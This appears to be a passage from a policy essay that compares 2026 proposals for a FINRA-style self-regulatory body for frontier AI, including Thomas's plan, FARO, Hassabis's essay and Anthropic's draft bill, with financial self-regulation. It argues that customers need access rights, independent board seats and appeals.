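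In July, Thomas published a more detailed version, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which changed the board's proposed makeup. Developers would elect a limited number of representatives, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, then to a supervising government agency and finally to a federal court.

Google proposed its own version, called FARO, in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in a personal essay. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and presumably of the AI companies too. Companies would fund the body and submit models at least 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Neither plan explained how appeals would work, and Thomas noted that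 the proposals so far didn't describe what would happen when a developer contested a finding.

Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, according to the version of the story in Claims Journal. It was unclear which tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

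These plans are all about safety, but a safety body would also affect competition. If it decided that a capability was too dangerous for general sale, most companies could not build on it. A body with no duty to consider access could decide this without asking whether a narrower restriction would work, so it should at least be required to ask. A separate regulator should hear customers' complaints, with technical advice from the safety body. That regulator could also run the audits of service quality that Besanson and Celani propose. Frazier makes a related argument for separating functions, warning that one private body that sets standards, investigates and punishes would have too much power over who may compete.

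### Where the plans stood in December 2026

The three largest American providers are going ahead without a government supervisor. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

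The companies had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The new body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce them.

Duball reported on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the voluntary document as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions open. The government finalised its own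 testing framework in August but was still keeping it secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

| Plan | Covers customers' access? | Board | Appeals | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April and July | No, safety only | One seat per developer plus independents in April; an independent majority in July | Board, agency, federal court | Proposal |
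| Google's FARO, June | No, safety only | Little detail | None described | Google is working on the industry body |
| Hassabis, July | No, safety only | Independent experts, open-source representatives and probably companies | None described | Led to the industry body |
| Bessent-linked plan, July | No, safety only | Not public | Not public | No announced decision |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No, safety only | Not public | Not public | Launch planned by early 2027 |
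| Anthropic's draft bill, October | No, safety only | None | A federal court decides whether to block a model | Not law; Anthropic promised changes |

A voluntary body could start sooner than one that needs a statute, but it could not give a refused customer an enforceable right. It would also lack an antitrust exemption, which Thomas wants Congress to create so that developers can coordinate on safety. If developers used the body to agree on which customers to exclude, they would be acting much as the New York Stock Exchange's members did in 1959, but they could not cite the Exchange Act as a defense.

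### Anthropic's draft bill

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, the Commerce Department could, by contrast, stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, puts the thresholds at more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that the judge would sit in Washington, DC.

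The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would also have to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

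If the bill's restrictions extended to export controls, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before a judge. It would probably have lost, since weaker models found the same flaws. Judicial review would be fairer to the developer and, indirectly, to the customers who lost the models. But a judge who needs proof of imminent catastrophe may act too late, particularly if the evidence comes from a new kind of test that experts still dispute.

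The draft also sets much looser requirements for the people who test models. These evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim compares this unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

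Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft circulated to lawmakers shows what a company is asking for. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

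When the government blocks one of its models, Anthropic wants a neutral judge, a high burden of proof and consideration of the harm from losing access. Its customers get none of these when Anthropic blocks them. A refusal affects one firm, while a government ban affects everyone, so a refused customer doesn't need a federal trial. The customer could still get written reasons and a quick decision from someone outside the company.

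### The record of self-regulation in finance

In the early 1990s many dealers on Nasdaq avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Two economists exposed the pattern in 1994. The dealers' self-regulator, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped it. The SEC investigated and found that large dealers had too much influence over the organisation, which had been lax with them but keen to pursue small firms that traded against the dealers' quotes. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

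FINRA now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the industry governors all agree, they need only two public votes for a majority. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

Critics still accuse FINRA of leniency towards the large firms that help fund it. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thought its fines so low that some big brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokers "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG is not neutral, because it advises law firms that work on securities disputes, but FINRA's decision to label no firms at all is still hard to justify.

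According to Thomas, the SEC has reviewed self-regulation several times and concluded that its expertise and flexibility are worth the risk of capture. Frazier recounts that in the 1930s SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". By 1975, however, Congress had seen enough failures to give the SEC much more control over exchanges' rules and decisions. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

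Thomas argues that AI companies would enforce safety rules because each wants its rivals inspected. That is plausible for safety, but the argument fails for access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete with their own customers, so all benefit from weak access rules, and none has much reason to report another for treating a start-up badly. Customers have a reason to complain, but they have no seats in any of these plans. The Exchange Act requires every exchange to have at least one director who represents investors and the companies whose shares it lists. An AI body with power over access should have several directors from businesses that buy models but do not sell them.

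The Act bars exchanges and FINRA from needlessly burdening competition, through their rules as well as their refusals, even when a rule has a respectable aim. Under this standard, the New York Stock Exchange would have had to explain what danger Silver's wires posed. The standard's weakness is that the SEC has to enforce it, and exchanges often justify their fees with boilerplate.

Thomas would rely mainly on agency oversight and public comment to catch anticompetitive rules, and thinks the risk is small because compliance costs little compared with training a frontier model. This may be true for other frontier developers, but for a 20-person company that builds on an API, an expensive security certificate could be the largest cost of getting access.

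A government supervisor could also abuse its position. Because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas expects any supervisor to be under political control and looks to the private board for independence. The technical agency Thomas would build on, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has been unstable. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had dropped its first choice because he used to work for Anthropic. Customers would therefore need the right to appeal to a court, even if most never used it.

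### Foreign users

Section 19(d) lets any "person aggrieved" by an exchange's refusal ask for a review, whatever their nationality. In finance, access for foreign firms generally depends on who supervises them. A foreign-owned broker can join an American exchange if it registers with the SEC and follows the same rules as everyone else. The EU lets foreign clearing houses serve European firms if the European Commission finds their home country's rules equivalent and ESMA recognises them. Regulators on both sides then share information, so neither has to supervise firms worldwide.

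The AI proposals deal with foreign developers and hardly mention foreign customers. Under Thomas's proposal, foreign developers would have to obey the American body's rules without having a vote, as foreign companies do when they list on American exchanges. Google suggests that each country should eventually test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies would trust an American body funded by American companies, and would reserve seats for allied governments.

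By contrast, the June directive went by nationality alone, a crude measure of risk that excludes a vetted British hospital engineer and admits an American criminal. Anthropic's own rule is narrower. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies more than half owned by firms from China and other places where it does not offer its services, wherever those companies operate. Ownership is at least related to the risk, since a parent company or its government could demand access. But Anthropic has not described a way for a Chinese firm's Singaporean subsidiary with strong safeguards to show that it is an exception.

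Recognition could also apply to customers. Britain's cybersecurity agency could check British security firms against agreed criteria, and American providers could accept its approvals as they accept a professional certificate. In return, Britain would investigate suspicious use and quickly suspend a firm if a provider raised an alarm. The system would suit countries with capable agencies and close ties to Washington. Firms elsewhere would need to apply directly to providers, as they do now.

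Britain's national security cases offer a partial model for refusals that rest on secret intelligence. A lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, can examine the evidence and argue for the excluded person without revealing it. An American advocate could do the same for a foreign security firm. This is worse than an open hearing because the advocate usually cannot ask the client about the evidence, but it would catch mistakes such as confusing two companies with similar names.

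Governments can also withdraw recognition for reasons unrelated to risk. In June 2019 the EU let its recognition of Switzerland's stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty, although nobody claimed the exchanges had become less safe. An agreement on AI access should therefore require a government to give several months' notice before it ends recognition, except in an emergency, so that a hospital abroad does not lose its security tools overnight because of a trade dispute.
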